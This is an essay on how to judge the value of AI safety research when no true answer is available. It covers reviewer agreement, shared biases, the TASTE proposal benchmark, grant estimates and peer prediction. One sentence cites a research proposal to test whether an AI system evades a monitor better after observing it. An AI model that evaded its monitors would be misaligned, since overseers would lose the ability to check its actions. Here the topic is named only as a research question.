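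A data source can also be unsuitable because it contains the others. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (2026) reports a triple collocation of a new satellite method, the US weather agency's existing satellite winds and weather balloons. ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, was a poor candidate for the trio because it uses both the balloon readings and the agency's winds, which accounts for some of its agreement with them. The researchers had also tuned the new method on balloon readings, so even their chosen trio may not be fully independent.

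Reviewers often sort papers into categories such as accept and reject instead of giving scores. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied this kind of data in patient records, where nobody knows the right entry. Their method starts with a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority view, and estimates how often each observer departs from it. The analyst then gives more weight to the observers who depart less, guesses again, and repeats this until the answers stop changing.

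Independence matters just as much here. Suppose half of a set of papers are sound and reviewers are equally likely to err in either direction. Two reviewers agree with each other on 90% of the papers, and each agrees with a third reviewer on 60%. If all three make mistakes independently, the first two must be right about 95% of the time and the third about 61%. But the same data would arise if the third reviewer were right 95% of the time and the first two were right 61% of the time and mostly made the same mistakes. In that case, Dawid and Skene's method would give the most accurate reviewer the least weight.

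### Two reviewers and a citation count

Now take some invented but plausible numbers for research. Reviewers A and B score the same papers, and their scores correlate at 0.40. Each reviewer's scores correlate with citations at 0.30. The formula gives

each reviewer: λ² = 0.40 × 0.30 / 0.30 = 0.40, so λ = 0.63

citations: λ² = 0.30 × 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.225, so λ = 0.47

On these figures a funder should trust one reviewer more than a citation count.

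But perhaps the reviewers trained in the same few departments and share a taste for elegant mathematics, which has nothing to do with value and does not affect citations. Suppose this taste accounts for 0.20 of the 0.40. Only the other 0.20 comes from value, so that is the number to put into the formula:

each reviewer: λ² = 0.20 × 0.30 / 0.30 = 0.20, so λ = 0.45

citations: λ² = 0.30 × 0.30 / 0.20 = 0.45, so λ = 0.67

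The ranking has reversed, so the funder should now prefer the citation count. The two measures are equally good when shared taste accounts for 0.10 of the correlation, and citations are better when it accounts for more. We can't tell from the three correlations how much it contributes.

Prestige is harder to deal with because it can affect both reviewers and citations. If prestige correlates at 0.5 with each reviewer's scores and at 0.4 with citations, it contributes 0.25 to the correlation between reviewers' scores and 0.20 to the correlation between each reviewer's scores and citations, leaving only the rest to be explained by value. The assumptions in each of the four rows below would produce the same data.

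| What produces the correlations | Each reviewer with value | Citations with value |
|---|---|---|
| Value alone | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Value, plus a taste that only reviewers share | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Value, plus prestige that affects all three | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Prestige alone | 0 | 0 |

In the last row the formula works, but 0.63 and 0.47 are correlations with prestige. The latent variable is whatever the three measures have in common, which may not be value even if we call it that.

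Even when the errors are independent, a measure's loading depends on which papers it is applied to. McColl and colleagues explain, for wind measurements, that an instrument's correlation with the truth depends on both its noise and how much the truth varies. A reviewer with a loading of 0.63 across all submissions would, with the same amount of error, have a loading of only 0.50 on a shortlist where the variance in value was half as large. Small samples also add uncertainty: with 100 papers, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.55.

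### More reviewers

More reviewers give a steadier score without correcting a bias they share, and the one-factor model shows how much that matters. If reviewers correlate with each other at 0.40 and each loads at λ, the average of n reviewers correlates with value at

λ / √(0.40 + 0.60/n)

| Number of reviewers | If they share only value | If they also share a taste |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
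| 3 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Infinitely many | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Averaging scores from infinitely many reviewers would remove their individual errors. But if the reviewers share a taste, half the variance in the average would come from value and half from taste, so the average would correlate with value at only 0.71. With this shared taste, a funder would need 14 reviewers to do better than a citation count.

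Checking reliability would not reveal whether the reviewers shared a taste. Two separate panels of 12 reviewers would correlate at 0.89 with each other either way, and a funder could easily mistake that figure for proof that the panels were accurate.

Adding a different kind of measure helps more. If we combine the citation count with the average of infinitely many reviewers who share a taste, weighting the two equally, the correlation with value rises from 0.71 to 0.80. This happens because the citation count's errors, though substantial, are unrelated to the reviewers' errors in this example.

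We could also test whether reviewers share a taste by adding a fourth measure whose errors are unrelated to those of the others. It would correlate more strongly with the reviewers' scores than with citations if those scores have only value in common, and more strongly with citations if they also reflect a shared taste. Adding a third reviewer with the same taste would not help, because the new correlations would fit both explanations equally well.

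### Different methods, different traits

Psychologists faced this problem early because many of their measures are questionnaires and ratings. A teacher who likes a child may rate that child highly for both honesty and diligence. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and looking at all the correlations together. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* gives ratings by parents, peers and teachers as examples of different methods.

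Good measures of the same trait should agree even when they use different methods, which is the convergent validity that Bornmann tested for. They should also agree more closely than measures of different traits that use the same method, which is part of discriminant validity.

Suppose reviewers rate papers for soundness and importance, and people who have tried to use the work rate the same two properties. The correlations in this example are invented.

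| Ratings | Same property? | Same judges? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness, by reviewers and by users | Yes | No | 0.30 |
| Importance, by reviewers and by users | Yes | No | 0.25 |
| Soundness and importance, both by reviewers | No | Yes | 0.65 |
| Soundness and importance, both by users | No | Yes | 0.55 |
| Soundness by one group, importance by the other | No | No | 0.20 |

The correlations depend much more on who is rating than on which quality they are rating. Reviewers who like a paper seem to give it high marks for everything. If this were because sound papers really are more important, reviewers' soundness ratings should also correlate with users' importance ratings, but that correlation is only 0.20. The two groups' soundness ratings correlate at 0.30, and the small gap between these figures is the best sign that both groups are picking up something specific to soundness.

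By the same reasoning, a measure is suspect if it predicts something it shouldn't. For example, Tong and colleagues' AI judge predicted publicity about as well as reviewers' scores.

Campbell and Fiske's approach works only to the extent that the methods differ. If reviewers and users both know that a paper comes from a famous laboratory, the laboratory's prestige can raise every number in the table, including the 0.30. Soundness can be tested by rerunning the experiment, which depends little on anyone's opinion, but the available methods for measuring risk reduction mostly rely on people's opinions or count how much attention a paper gets.

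### A simulated second panel

The UK's national panels grade each paper only once, so we don't know how closely a second panel would agree. Traag and Waltman simulated a second panel in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*. They assumed that each paper has a hidden value and that these values follow a lognormal distribution, in which most are modest and a few are very large. In their model, the typical value differs between departments. The simulated reviewers perceive the hidden value multiplied by a random error that averages 1, and they award the top grade, 4*, if the perceived value passes a threshold.

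Nobody knew how large the reviewers' error was, so Traag and Waltman tried two sizes. With the smaller error, reviewers typically misjudge a paper's value by a factor of about 1.4, and with the larger, by a factor of about 2.7. For each paper, they drew a hidden value consistent with the grade it had received, drew a new error, and graded the paper again. They did this 1,000 times and compared each department's simulated share of 4* papers with its actual share.

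In physics, departments' shares of 4* papers correlated at 0.86 with their shares of highly cited papers. The real panel agreed with the simulated ones about as closely when the error was large. Replacing the panel with citations would typically change a physics department's share of 4* papers by just under 3 percentage points, roughly 1 point more than a second panel would. In mathematics, the correlation with citations was only 0.39.

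These results measure agreement. Traag and Waltman assumed both the hidden value in their simulation and the size of the reviewers' errors. They set each department's typical value from the panel's grades, so if the panel had been too generous to a famous department, the simulation would overstate the value of that department's papers, and every simulated panel would overrate them too.

Oxford's physics department would have had 22% fewer 4* papers if citations had decided the ratings. The simulated panels with the smaller error gave it between 14% fewer and 9% more, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. Reviewers may overrate Oxford, or citations may underrate it. Traag and Waltman say that settling such questions requires "an independent third measure".

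Using data from Italy's national research assessment, Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo (2020) found in *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level* that citation metrics generally agreed with a reviewer about as well as two reviewers agreed with each other. In the one-factor model, three equal correlations imply three equal loadings, so the metrics would measure the hidden value as well as a reviewer does. If the reviewers share a taste that doesn't affect the metrics, the metrics are better than a reviewer. If journal prestige sways reviewers and also raises citations, the model overestimates the loadings of both the reviewers and the metrics.

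### Holding the paper fixed

Researchers can measure some errors without seeing value at all, by comparing two judgments of the same paper. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Cite-seeing and Reviewing*, wanted to know whether reviewers are kinder to submissions that cite their work. A simple comparison of scores would not show this, because papers that cite the right people may also be better papers. They therefore used submissions that had at least one reviewer whose work the paper cited and at least one whose work it did not:

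score from a cited reviewer = quality + effect of the citation + other influences

score from an uncited reviewer = quality + other influences

Subtracting one reviewer's score for a paper from another's removes the paper's quality, whatever it is. The researchers then allowed for differences in the reviewers' expertise, seniority and interest in the paper.

Reviewers at both conferences studied were biased toward papers that cited their work. At EC, a conference on economics and computation, a citation added about 0.23 points on a five-point scale. At ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, it added 0.16 points on a six-point scale across 1,031 submissions. A stricter comparison of closely matched reviewers gave 0.42, but it covered only 60 submissions and had a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.73. A full extra point from one reviewer moved a paper up the ranking by 11% on average, so the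 typical effect of a citation is small, though it could decide a borderline case.

The study was observational, and Stelmakh and colleagues acknowledge that cited reviewers might be more lenient for some reason they did not measure. Uncited reviewers may also be justified in giving a lower score if the paper should have discussed their work. The researchers removed such cases from two of the three analyses. They could not do so in the large ICML analysis, where they estimated that about 5% of the uncited reviewers had a justified complaint.

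*Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations* (Traag, 2019) held papers fixed in a different way, by comparing preprints with their published versions. It used about 727,000 papers, mostly in physics and mathematics. In its model, a preprint attracts citations at its own underlying rate, and publication multiplies that rate by a number that depends on the journal. For condensed matter physics papers published in 2016, the multiplier was between 6.0 and 9.9 for *Nature* and between 7.5 and 12.0 for *Science*.

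Citations attract more citations, so multipliers of this size have a large effect on the final count. Traag estimates that a paper with about 200 citations in *Nature* would have had almost 350 in *Science*, and fewer than 10 if it had stayed a preprint. He warns that these figures are very uncertain. He assumed that a journal helps all its papers equally, and he counted only citations from published articles, which may exaggerate the effect. Prestigious journals also selected papers that were already attracting citations faster, so publication in those journals explains only part of the papers' high counts.

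Neither study measures value. Subtracting one reviewer's score from the other's removes the paper's quality, but also any error the reviewers share. If both overrate a fashionable method by the same amount, the difference between their scores is unchanged. Traag's underlying citation rate includes the author's reputation as well as the paper's merits, and he says he did not study quality.

The journal effect bears on whether citations and ratings have independent errors. In *Citation models and research evaluation*, Traag points to several studies, including Bornmann and Leydesdorff's, in which ratings and citations hardly correlated after controlling for the journal, though some of the agreement remained in Bornmann's larger study. If quality directly raised both, the better papers within a journal should have had higher ratings and more citations. If quality affects citations only by getting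 a paper into a better journal, the journal may be a better indicator than the citation count. If the journal's name influences both raters and citers, their errors are dependent and the loadings are too high.

### Measures that feed on one another

Applying the formula to alignment papers requires three measures with unrelated errors. The obvious candidates are conference reviews, attention on forums such as LessWrong, citations and grants, but these can all affect one another. A popular post brings a paper readers, some of whom cite it. A grant-maker may also see the post, or ask advice from people who voted for it, and a resulting grant then pays for follow-up papers that cite the original. Conference reviewers may have read the work on a forum months earlier, with its authors' names, votes and comments, so anonymizing the submission achieves less than it would in other fields. In such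 a small field, one person could easily review a paper, vote for it, cite it and advise on its authors' next grant.

When two measures share errors, the formula overstates how good both are and understates how good the third is. Suppose forum votes and grants correlate at 0.60, and each correlates at 0.20 with the ratings of an outside expert who never reads the forum. The formula gives votes and grants a loading of 0.77 each and the expert 0.26. But if 0.50 of the 0.60 arises because grant-makers follow the forum, the true loadings are 0.32 for votes and grants and 0.63 for the expert. The expert's ratings are then the best of the three measures, but the formula ranks them last because they don't share the forum's errors.

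When a grant-maker carefully weighs reviews, forum discussion and citations, the resulting decision may well be the best single estimate of a paper's value. But it cannot serve as an independent check on those sources, just as ERA5 cannot independently check the observations used to produce it.

Timing can remove some of these influences. Stelmakh and colleagues used only the initial reviews, which reviewers wrote before discussing the papers. Somebody could collect ratings of alignment papers before the authors post them, and keep the ratings secret until the citations have been counted. Then neither could affect the other. The raters might still make the same mistake if they had all learned how AI could go wrong from the same few essays.

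Physicists could estimate the error that their wind measurements share, but we have no comparable theory of which mistakes alignment researchers share. Researchers can instead try a range of assumptions and report all the results. In the example with two reviewers and a citation count, suppose only that citations do not reflect any taste the reviewers share. Each reviewer's correlation with value could then be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.63, and that of citations anywhere from 0.47 to 1.

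## Do independent judges of AI safety research agree, and what does agreement show?

The calculations in the previous section used hypothetical correlations between judges. Most measured correlations come from machine learning, which includes most technical AI safety research. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, has twice had two independent committees review the same papers.

### Two committees for the same papers

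In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) look back at the first experiment, which they ran as programme chairs in 2014. They picked about 10% of the submissions at random and sent each one to both committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43 (26%). If each committee had accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would have disagreed on 37.5% on average. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

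*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2021 repeat of the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions, and each again rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. They agreed least on which papers to highlight at the conference. One chose 29 and the other 25, with only three in common.

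The organisers then showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews of papers that only one committee had accepted. Respondents called the paper borderline in 48% of replies, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in 7%.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment since. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, instead used public scores from ICLR to estimate how often two committees there would have disagreed. The estimates for 2017 to 2025 were between 20% and 25%, with no clear trend. They may be a little low, because the same method gave 21.9% for the 2021 experiment, where the committees actually disagreed about 26.6% of the papers that stayed in the process to the end.

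In 2014 the two committees' average scores for a paper correlated at 0.55. For averages of three reviews, this implies that single reviews correlated at about 0.29. In the one-factor model, a single reviewer's scores would then correlate with value at 0.54, the square root of 0.29, or at less if reviewers share a taste. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) reports that two reviewers' scores for the same submission correlated at only 0.16 at a 2023 conference on computational neuroscience, so a single reviewer's scores there would correlate with value at no more than 0.40.

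Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether the committees had picked the right papers. They had no record of which papers should have been accepted, so they looked up citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

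That may be too harsh on the reviewers, because most accepted papers had high scores, and a correlation shrinks when the range of scores is narrow. For ICLR, which posts every submission it reviews, *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.55 between scores and citation ranks for papers from 2019 to 2023, although acceptance itself brings a paper readers, which may inflate the correlation.

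The 2014 reviewers also rated their confidence in their own reviews. Among accepted papers, this confidence predicted citations better (a correlation of 0.25) than the reviewers' quality ratings did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

The closest equivalent for AI safety is *TASTE*, published by Baig, Joren and Benton in August 2026. They were building a benchmark to test how well AI models can tell good safety research proposals from bad ones, so they first had to find out whether human researchers could agree.

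They started from 93 proposals researchers wrote for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship run by the AI company Anthropic. One of the company's models, Claude Opus 4.6, generated questions that might have led to those proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer the questions. After several rounds of selection, mostly by AI, 135 proposals remained, three for each of 45 questions. One was to test whether an AI system gets better at evading a monitor if it can observe the monitor at work.

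Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals in sets of three, with four researchers assigned to each set. Each researcher first worked alone, scoring each proposal in the set from 1 to 5 and rating their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each person revised their own scores.

Baig and colleagues compared each person's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. These two were held-out judges, meaning that their ratings were not used to make the label they were testing. If one researcher simply persuaded the other, the partners would agree more with each other but would have no reason to agree more with the other pair.

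| Confidence of the person whose preference is being tested | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Guessing would give 50% agreement. Across all preferences, agreement fell slightly after discussion, from 53% to 49%. The rise from 53% to 68% that Baig and colleagues emphasise compares all preferences before discussion with only the most confident ones afterwards, which are fewer than a fifth of the total.

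Among strongly confident preferences, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. This is encouraging, but each figure rests on only about 60 to 75 comparisons, so chance could easily account for the difference. When Baig and colleagues instead averaged each confident researcher's original scores with the discussion partner's, agreement was only 57%. They take this as a sign that talking adds something that averaging does not.

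The initial 53% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1 between two researchers' scores. One reason may be that the proposals were too similar. The same model wrote all of them, AI graders had already removed the weaker ones, and 72% of the researchers' scores were 2s or 3s. The same researchers might agree much more on a mixture of excellent and very weak proposals.

They also had only 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals individually and another hour to discuss them, or about six minutes of reading and four of discussion per proposal. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) allows two hours for a proper review of a conference paper. The proposals were only about 250 words long, but a researcher deciding whether to spend four months on one would want to check earlier work and think about how the experiment could fail. The 53% therefore measures agreement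 between first impressions, and considered opinions might agree more closely.

### What the 77% refers to

To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals for which one researcher had been strongly confident after discussion and had given scores at least two points apart, which left 166 pairs. The two proposals in a pair could answer different questions. Because a few proposals appeared in many pairs, they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. They could test 85 of these against the scores of held-out judges, who favoured the same proposal as the original researcher 77% of the time.

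When a confident researcher saw a big difference between two proposals, other researchers usually saw a difference in the same direction. The 77% figure covers only these pairs, so it does not mean that safety researchers agree about 77% of proposals. If we asked people which of two strangers was older, and kept only the pairs in which somebody felt sure and guessed a gap of 20 years, agreement would rise simply because we had thrown out the hard pairs.

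Throwing out hard pairs makes sense for a benchmark, because we learn nothing from a model's failure to give an answer that experts reject half the time. The filter also used only the scores of the researcher who supplied the label, so it did not guarantee that anyone else would agree. But Baig and colleagues justify their filters by showing that the filters raised agreement in the same data, so agreement might be lower on new proposals. Filtering by confidence may also favour proposals that are easy to understand over those whose merits are clear, if Cortes and Lawrence are right about why reviewers feel confident.

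Three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, and one of them supplied 38. Four proposals appeared ten times each, and agreement on the 52 pairs without them was about 70%.

Baig and colleagues then tested 19 AI models on the benchmark. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the label 60% of the time, and the others scored between 41% and 59%. On the 52 pairs without the four most frequent proposals, Fable 5 matched it 62% of the time, much closer to the humans' 70%. The comparison also somewhat favours the humans, because they talked to a partner before giving their final scores and each model worked alone.

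As with the journal tiers, a model scored against these labels would lose points for being right where the researchers were wrong. The instructions also pushed the researchers towards a common view, because following them meant partly predicting what colleagues think. Baig and colleagues asked for preferences "that an experienced AI alignment researcher in that domain would agree with", and they defined the top score as an idea at the level of a full-time researcher.

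### Six opinions of the same grants

Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, asked about something much closer to true value, the grants' counterfactual value in hindsight and relative to one another. He wanted estimates from six people whose judgment he trusted. His post refers to nine grants but lists eight, ranging from $100,000 to $1,145,000. The ninth is presumably a grant to Michael Cohen and Dmitri Krasheninnikov that the post mentions later.

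The participants made their first estimates in two ways. In one, they compared grants two at a time, and software turned the answers into a value for each grant. In the other, they compared each grant with a typical grant of its kind, then compared the typical grants with a larger reference point, a year of work by Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences. They gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right value.

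In many cases, one person's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap. This inconsistency is a more basic problem than disagreement between judges. If a person's answer depends this much on how the question is asked, a second person's agreement with one of the answers is weak evidence that it is right.

About a month later the participants discussed the grants for an hour and made new estimates. Sempere found that these were mostly in agreement, by which he means that the ranges overlapped. For a grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI, the six ranges, in order of their lower ends, were:

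- −16 to 54
- 0.1 to 1000
- 20 to 180
- 23 to 233
- 41 to 124
- 48 to 90

The participants divided roughly 100 points among all the grants. These ranges overlap, but only between 48 and 54. The range that runs up to 1000 is so wide that almost any estimate would be consistent with it. The first range on the list allows that the grant may have done harm, while the last puts its value at nearly half of the total or more, so it would be misleading to tell a funder that these six people agreed.

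The participants were not independent before the discussion either. Sempere had given them a briefing that included some of his own opinions, which several found useful and others complained about. One of the six did not attend the discussion and only read the notes. Sempere regards the convergence as "a weak and positive signal of accuracy". He suggests comparing it with estimates from a separate group that had worked independently. Baig and colleagues later did roughly this with their second pair.

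### Predicting whom mentors will choose

MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people per cohort with AI safety mentors, tried to measure the research taste of applicants for its summer 2026 cohort by asking them to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the applicants' scores with mentors' decisions about which applicants to rank.

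The taste test had an AUC of 0.634, which means that a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked would score higher than one whom no mentor ranked about 63% of the time. Guessing would again give 50%. With 393 applicants, the plausible range for the AUC was 0.570 to 0.694. Mentors ranked 47% of applicants whose results exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose results fell below. A composite score for research experience, technical skill and soft skills did about as well, with an AUC of 0.624. The two scores hardly correlated (0.03), so the taste test seems to measure something that the composite misses.

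The test may save mentors time. But the mentors' choices are also judgments, made before any of the research took place, so the result shows only that one judgment of an applicant modestly predicts another. Even that may be partly because the scores influenced the mentors. MATS notes that mentors rarely ranked 24 high-scoring applicants whom it flagged for misusing AI tools, and it infers that mentors looked past those scores. If mentors could see the scores, some probably ranked applicants higher for scoring well. The test was also optional, and the applicants who took it were stronger on average than those who did not.

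A better check would be to hide the scores from mentors and compare those scores with the research the fellows later produced. Somebody would still have to judge that research, but at least they could read the finished work.

### Shared evidence or shared habits

There is a good case for treating convergence as evidence of accuracy. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both had found the text confusing. A short conversation can fix these problems. If two pairs fix them separately, their judgments should move closer together, because all four people are now judging what the proposal says.

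Sempere also appeals to a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann. Roughly, if two people start from the same beliefs, reason correctly and know each other's conclusions, they cannot go on disagreeing. Whether people come to agree would then be a sign of whether they meet these conditions.

But the theorem requires the same starting beliefs, which safety researchers do not have. In the *TASTE* discussions, the largest group of disagreements (23%) came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. The theorem also doesn't imply that people who agree are right, because two people who start from the same false belief can reason perfectly and reach the same false conclusion.

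The conference data give more reason for doubt. Huang cites two studies of peer review. At ICLR, reviewers of the same paper disagreed about 9–10% less after the authors replied. At a language-technology conference, reviewers moved their scores towards their colleagues'. If reviewers move closer because they have learned something true about the paper, separate committees judging that paper should also move closer to each other. But at NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely rose, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it.

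The 2014 experiment may show the same thing. From about 6,000 scores, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after allowing for harsh and lenient reviewers, half of the variation in scores came from the paper and half from the reviewer's opinion. Two reviewers' scores for the same papers should then correlate at 0.50, and the average scores of two groups of three reviewers at 0.75. The actual correlation between committees was only 0.55. One possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee agreed partly because they had read each other's comments.

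Researchers should therefore report agreement before discussion separately from agreement after it, because the two are different kinds of evidence. Judges who haven't yet talked can't defer to each other, but some of their disagreement comes from carelessness. Discussion reduces careless errors, but a confident or senior judge may persuade the others. Baig and colleagues removed most of the effect of this deference by comparing the results with the judgments of a pair who took no part in the discussion.

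Having pairs judge proposals separately doesn't remove the effect of common training. All ten *TASTE* researchers came through MATS or Constellation, a research centre for AI safety. If everyone at these places has learned that a certain kind of experiment is promising, two pairs who discuss a proposal separately can still both reach the standard opinion. A more demanding test would use held-out judges from elsewhere, such as computer security researchers or people who left the field because they disagreed with it. If they also preferred the same proposals, common training would be a less likely explanation for the agreement.

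AI tools may be another common influence on reviewers. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used a language model to list the problems each review raised and match them across reviews of the same paper. At ICLR, the overlap between two reviews rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. In those two years, two reviews that a detector flagged as containing AI-generated or AI-edited text overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper.

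Gusev doesn't claim that AI use caused this difference, and overlap also rose among unflagged reviews. But reviewers who consult similar models may well get similar criticisms. *APRES* (2026), which describes a system for reviewing and revising papers, found that AI reviewers agreed especially often when they came from the same family of models. A third reviewer of an ICLR paper now identifies an average of 5.46 problems that the first two missed, down from 6.12 a year earlier. Editors who saw only that reviewers agreed more might instead conclude that reviewing had improved.

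### Consensus can be wrong

Judges can agree closely and still judge badly, although low agreement does limit how good a single judge can be. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that would agree perfectly but choose badly because both accept whichever papers list the most references.

The same issue affects proposals to improve peer review. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a process in which authors first rank short summaries of one another's papers and only the finalists get full reviews. They calculate that it would accept 95.5% of the papers between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% under the current system. Their model defines the top papers as those that readers' shared judgment ranks highest, because the NeurIPS experiments measured only how far readers agree. They acknowledge that a taste every reader shares therefore counts as quality, even if it is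 mistaken. Their process might well find the papers the field likes best while taking about half as much of reviewers' time, which would be an improvement even if the field's taste were sometimes wrong.

Cortes and Lawrence also argue that it may be better for committees to make different mistakes than the same ones. A type of paper that one committee unfairly rejects then has a chance with another. This matters for AI safety, which has few large funders. If they all wrongly doubt the same approach, nobody funds it or finds out that they were wrong. If they disagree, some money goes to bad projects, but a good but unpopular project is more likely to be funded.

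### When judges want different things

Some disagreement reflects different priorities rather than error. In 21% of the *TASTE* disagreements, researchers gave different weights to importance, tractability (how feasible the work is) and novelty. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a proposal because it was the simplest first step towards an answer, while her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another. She came to rate his choice as highly as her own, but neither changed their original ranking.

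If the aim is to reduce risk, the weights given to importance, tractability and novelty are only partly a matter of taste. Importance is how much difference success would make, and tractability affects how likely success is. Novelty matters because work adds little if someone else has already done it or soon will. Someone who values novelty for its own sake is using the wrong criterion for this purpose.

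Yet judges can disagree because they have different purposes. A mentor choosing a four-month project for two fellows should insist on tractability, while a funder with fifty projects can include a few long shots. One could give a proposal a 4 and the other a 2, and both could be right. The average, 3, would not help either of them decide.

Even people who know the work equally well disagree about its quality. In a survey of NeurIPS authors that Beygelzimer and colleagues describe, co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better. Misreading can explain little of this disagreement. Cortes and Lawrence recommend scoring clarity, rigour, significance and originality separately and deciding as a committee how to combine the scores. Judges who disagreed about a paper could then see whether they rated its rigour differently or just gave rigour different weight.

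Disagreements about how well a technique will generalise are different, because at least one side is wrong and an experiment may eventually show which. They should be recorded separately. If a single overall score combines them with differences in purpose, nobody can later check who was right.

### A journal that could test its own reviewers

The Alignment Journal, which is new and open for submissions, could collect evidence of this kind. Its founders think existing venues waste expert judgment. In their plans for the journal, they describe traditional journals as slow and unfamiliar with alignment, and machine-learning conferences as too focused on short-term gains in AI capabilities, with rushed, poorly motivated reviewers. They think workshops are bad at filtering out weak papers.

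Their main remedy is to pay reviewers, and they expected to pay about $500 to $2,000 a paper. In one possible schedule, a standard review of a 20-page paper would earn $500, plus $100 for each week it was early, and an excellent review would earn double the base rate. They tried a cheaper version at a 2025 conference, offering $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. Payment should at least get reviewers to spend more than the few minutes per proposal that the *TASTE* researchers had. But an editor, an author or another reviewer has to decide whether a review is excellent. These payments reward thoroughness and speed, and paying for accuracy would require some way to tell which reviewers were right.

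The journal also publishes a summary of the reviews with every paper. Under the original plan, one reviewer draws on the whole discussion to write the summary, which covers the paper's strengths and weaknesses, how it relates to earlier work and who should read it. The founders object to reducing weeks of expert reading to a single accept-or-reject verdict. Unlike an acceptance, a dated public statement of a paper's weaknesses also gives later readers something to check.

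However, the summaries have serious gaps as validation data. Rejected papers will not have them, so nobody will be able to see whether the reviewers turned away something valuable. Authors who object to a summary and cannot get it changed may withdraw the paper, which could remove some of the harshest summaries and will encourage reviewers to be tactful. Each summary also comes after the reviewers have talked, so it cannot show whether they agreed beforehand.

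The founders' promise to publish aggregated data about the review process may be more useful. If the journal records each reviewer's scores before and after discussion, it could report how much reviewers of alignment research agreed at each stage, which nobody has yet done for complete papers. It will need a fair number of papers, because each gets only two or three reviewers. The journal also invites researchers to nominate themselves to review particular papers. These volunteers should know the subject and want to read the work, but they may also share an enthusiasm for the topic. The journal could check for this by giving some papers to a second panel, chosen by its editors from outside the field.

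## Can judges be rewarded for accuracy when no answer will ever arrive?

Unlike the Alignment Journal, an organiser who pays weather forecasters can reward them for accuracy, because by the end of the next day everyone knows whether it rained. A common scoring method, the logarithmic rule, is to take the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect score is 0 and all others are negative. If she thinks there is a 70% chance of rain, her expected score is −0.61 if she says 70% and −0.76 if she exaggerates to 90%. The logarithmic rule is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

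Nobody will observe how much a paper reduced the risk from AI, so an organiser can compare a judge's report only with other judges' reports. If the organiser simply paid judges for agreeing, a judge who disliked a generally popular paper would earn more by hiding her opinion.

### Peer prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004), proposed a remedy called peer prediction for reviews of products, papers and proposals. In their worked example, applied here to papers, half of all papers are strong. Reviewers like 85% of strong papers and 45% of weak ones, or 65% overall. A reviewer who dislikes a paper should conclude that it is probably weak, but that the next reviewer still has a 54% chance of liking it. If the journal paid her for agreeing with that reviewer, she would say that she liked it.

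Under peer prediction she still reports only her impression. A computer works out what her report implies about the next reviewer, then scores that prediction by the logarithmic rule. Her options, given that she disliked the paper, are:

| Her report | Implied chance that the next reviewer is favourable | Score if the next reviewer is favourable | Score if not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
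| Unfavourable (honest) | 54% | −0.62 | −0.78 | −0.69 |
| Favourable | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.75 |

Reviewers earn a higher reward for honesty, because a false report makes the computer's estimate of the chance that the next reviewer will like the paper too high. This holds only if the next reviewer is also honest, so honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by being the only one to change strategy.

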